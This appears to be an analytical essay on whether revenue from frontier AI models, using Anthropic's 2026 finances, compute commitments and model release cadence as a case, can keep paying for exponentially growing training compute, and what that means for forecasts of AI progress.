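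A training run can also cost a company sales, a loss that doesn't appear in its accounts. Anthropic reports that its customers want more compute than it can supply, so the chips it uses for training could have served them instead. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on serving compute brought in almost $7 of revenue on average. An extra dollar would probably have brought in less, because the company presumably served its most valuable customers first. Still, while compute is scarce, a run that costs $600 million in chips may cost the company considerably more in lost sales.

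In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion of compute bought at short notice. Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds its long-term supply, and usually pays more for it. The loss is therefore weak evidence about returns to training. Its much larger nine-month net loss of $104 billion came mostly from an accounting charge, which arose because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes more expensive on paper.

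#### How long does a model earn?

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, only ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $1.3 billion a week, and in Ramp's data, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models a month after its release. As a rough estimate, a flagship with the same share of Anthropic's total revenue would bring in about $150 million a week, or $100 million after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. It would therefore recover about $1 billion in ten weeks.

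That is enough to pay for a run of the size estimated above, but not one costing $5 billion. It also includes money that Anthropic would have earned without the flagship. If half of Fable's customers would otherwise have bought Opus at a similar profit, the flagship added only about $500 million.

However, a training run can stay useful for longer than the ten weeks a version lasts, because a developer can build several versions on one pretrained model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. If three successive versions share one large run, the developer has 30 weeks to recover its cost. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether Fable 5.2 needed a new pretraining run.

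Some runs earn nothing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed," Financial Express reports. If one run in four fails, each successful run must earn back the cost of one and a third runs. Its revenue may also have to help fund a more expensive successor. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, a run started six months after the last one costs nearly twice as much.

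#### Paying for the next few years

Anthropic has already committed to much more compute. Observer puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion on an annualised basis, so revenue has to keep growing to cover those payments as well as salaries and other costs. However, the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the IPO.

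Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of its main infrastructure deals, by value. But it can leave its SpaceXAI contract, which is worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The company also uses one pool of compute for all its work, so it can move chips from training to serving customers if larger runs stop being worthwhile. The commitments make a large increase in Anthropic's total compute likely, but they don't fix the size of its training runs.

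### What should forecasters change?

Steady improvement in models can look like a slowdown, an acceleration or neither, depending on the measure. The table assumes that a model's 50% time horizon keeps doubling and that success falls with task length at the rate implied by METR's data. A failure costs $20 on a one-hour task and $4,000 on a 40-hour task.

| 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Value of the last doubling | Success on 40-hour tasks | Value of the last doubling |
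|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 86% | – | 20% | – |
| 16 hours | 92% | $1.18 | 31% | $450 |
| 32 hours | 95% | $0.72 | 45% | $560 |
| 64 hours | 97% | $0.42 | 60% | $590 |

Progress would appear to be fading on the one-hour benchmark even as the time horizon kept growing exponentially. Revenue could follow either pattern, depending on what a developer sells. Each doubling would be worth less to customers who mainly buy help with short tasks but slightly more to those who buy finished projects, at least until success on those projects also neared 100%.

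Forecasters should therefore specify which tasks they expect to pay for the compute. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue from AI a "singularly important" measure because training compute has grown exponentially only with enough growth in revenue and investment to support it. If that money stops growing, the gap in compute between frontier developers and everyone else may shrink. Fogelson and colleagues also show that if compute grew more slowly, as a power of time, the same measures would eventually converge, but later.

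At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year. If research compute costs grew 3.5-fold, their share of revenue would fall from 36% to about 28%. But if revenue growth slowed to 20% a quarter, or roughly twofold a year, research compute would take 61% of revenue after one year and 104% after two. Anthropic would then have to rely on investors or increase its spending more slowly.

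Small changes in revenue growth thus greatly affect compute forecasts, but one quarter is a poor guide to growth. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again by the end of 2026, while Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on tokens in August and September. About 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for most of the spending, largely for engineering, so a forecaster would learn more from whether programmers keep giving AI longer projects than from how many offices buy a chatbot.

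Because developers order compute more than a year ahead, a fall in revenue growth may not slow compute growth immediately. Decisions that have little to do with returns could also affect compute growth. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the improvement of AI capabilities because of the risks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

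Whether a forecast predicts fast or slow AI progress often depends on whether it assumes compute will keep growing. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown in compute growth implied by OpenAI's spending projections delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033, partly because it also slows the discovery of better methods. If AI systems took over much of the research and made better use of each experiment, as Anthropic hopes, the delay could be shorter.

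If Ord is right that further gains will come mostly from longer reasoning rather than more reinforcement learning, progress could be slower for a different reason. Capabilities could keep rising in tests while most customers decline to pay for the extra inference compute. If Epoch AI is also right that the cost of a given capability falls quickly, new capabilities would first reach customers for whom a failure costs $4,000, and would take a year or two to become cheap enough for handling refund queries.
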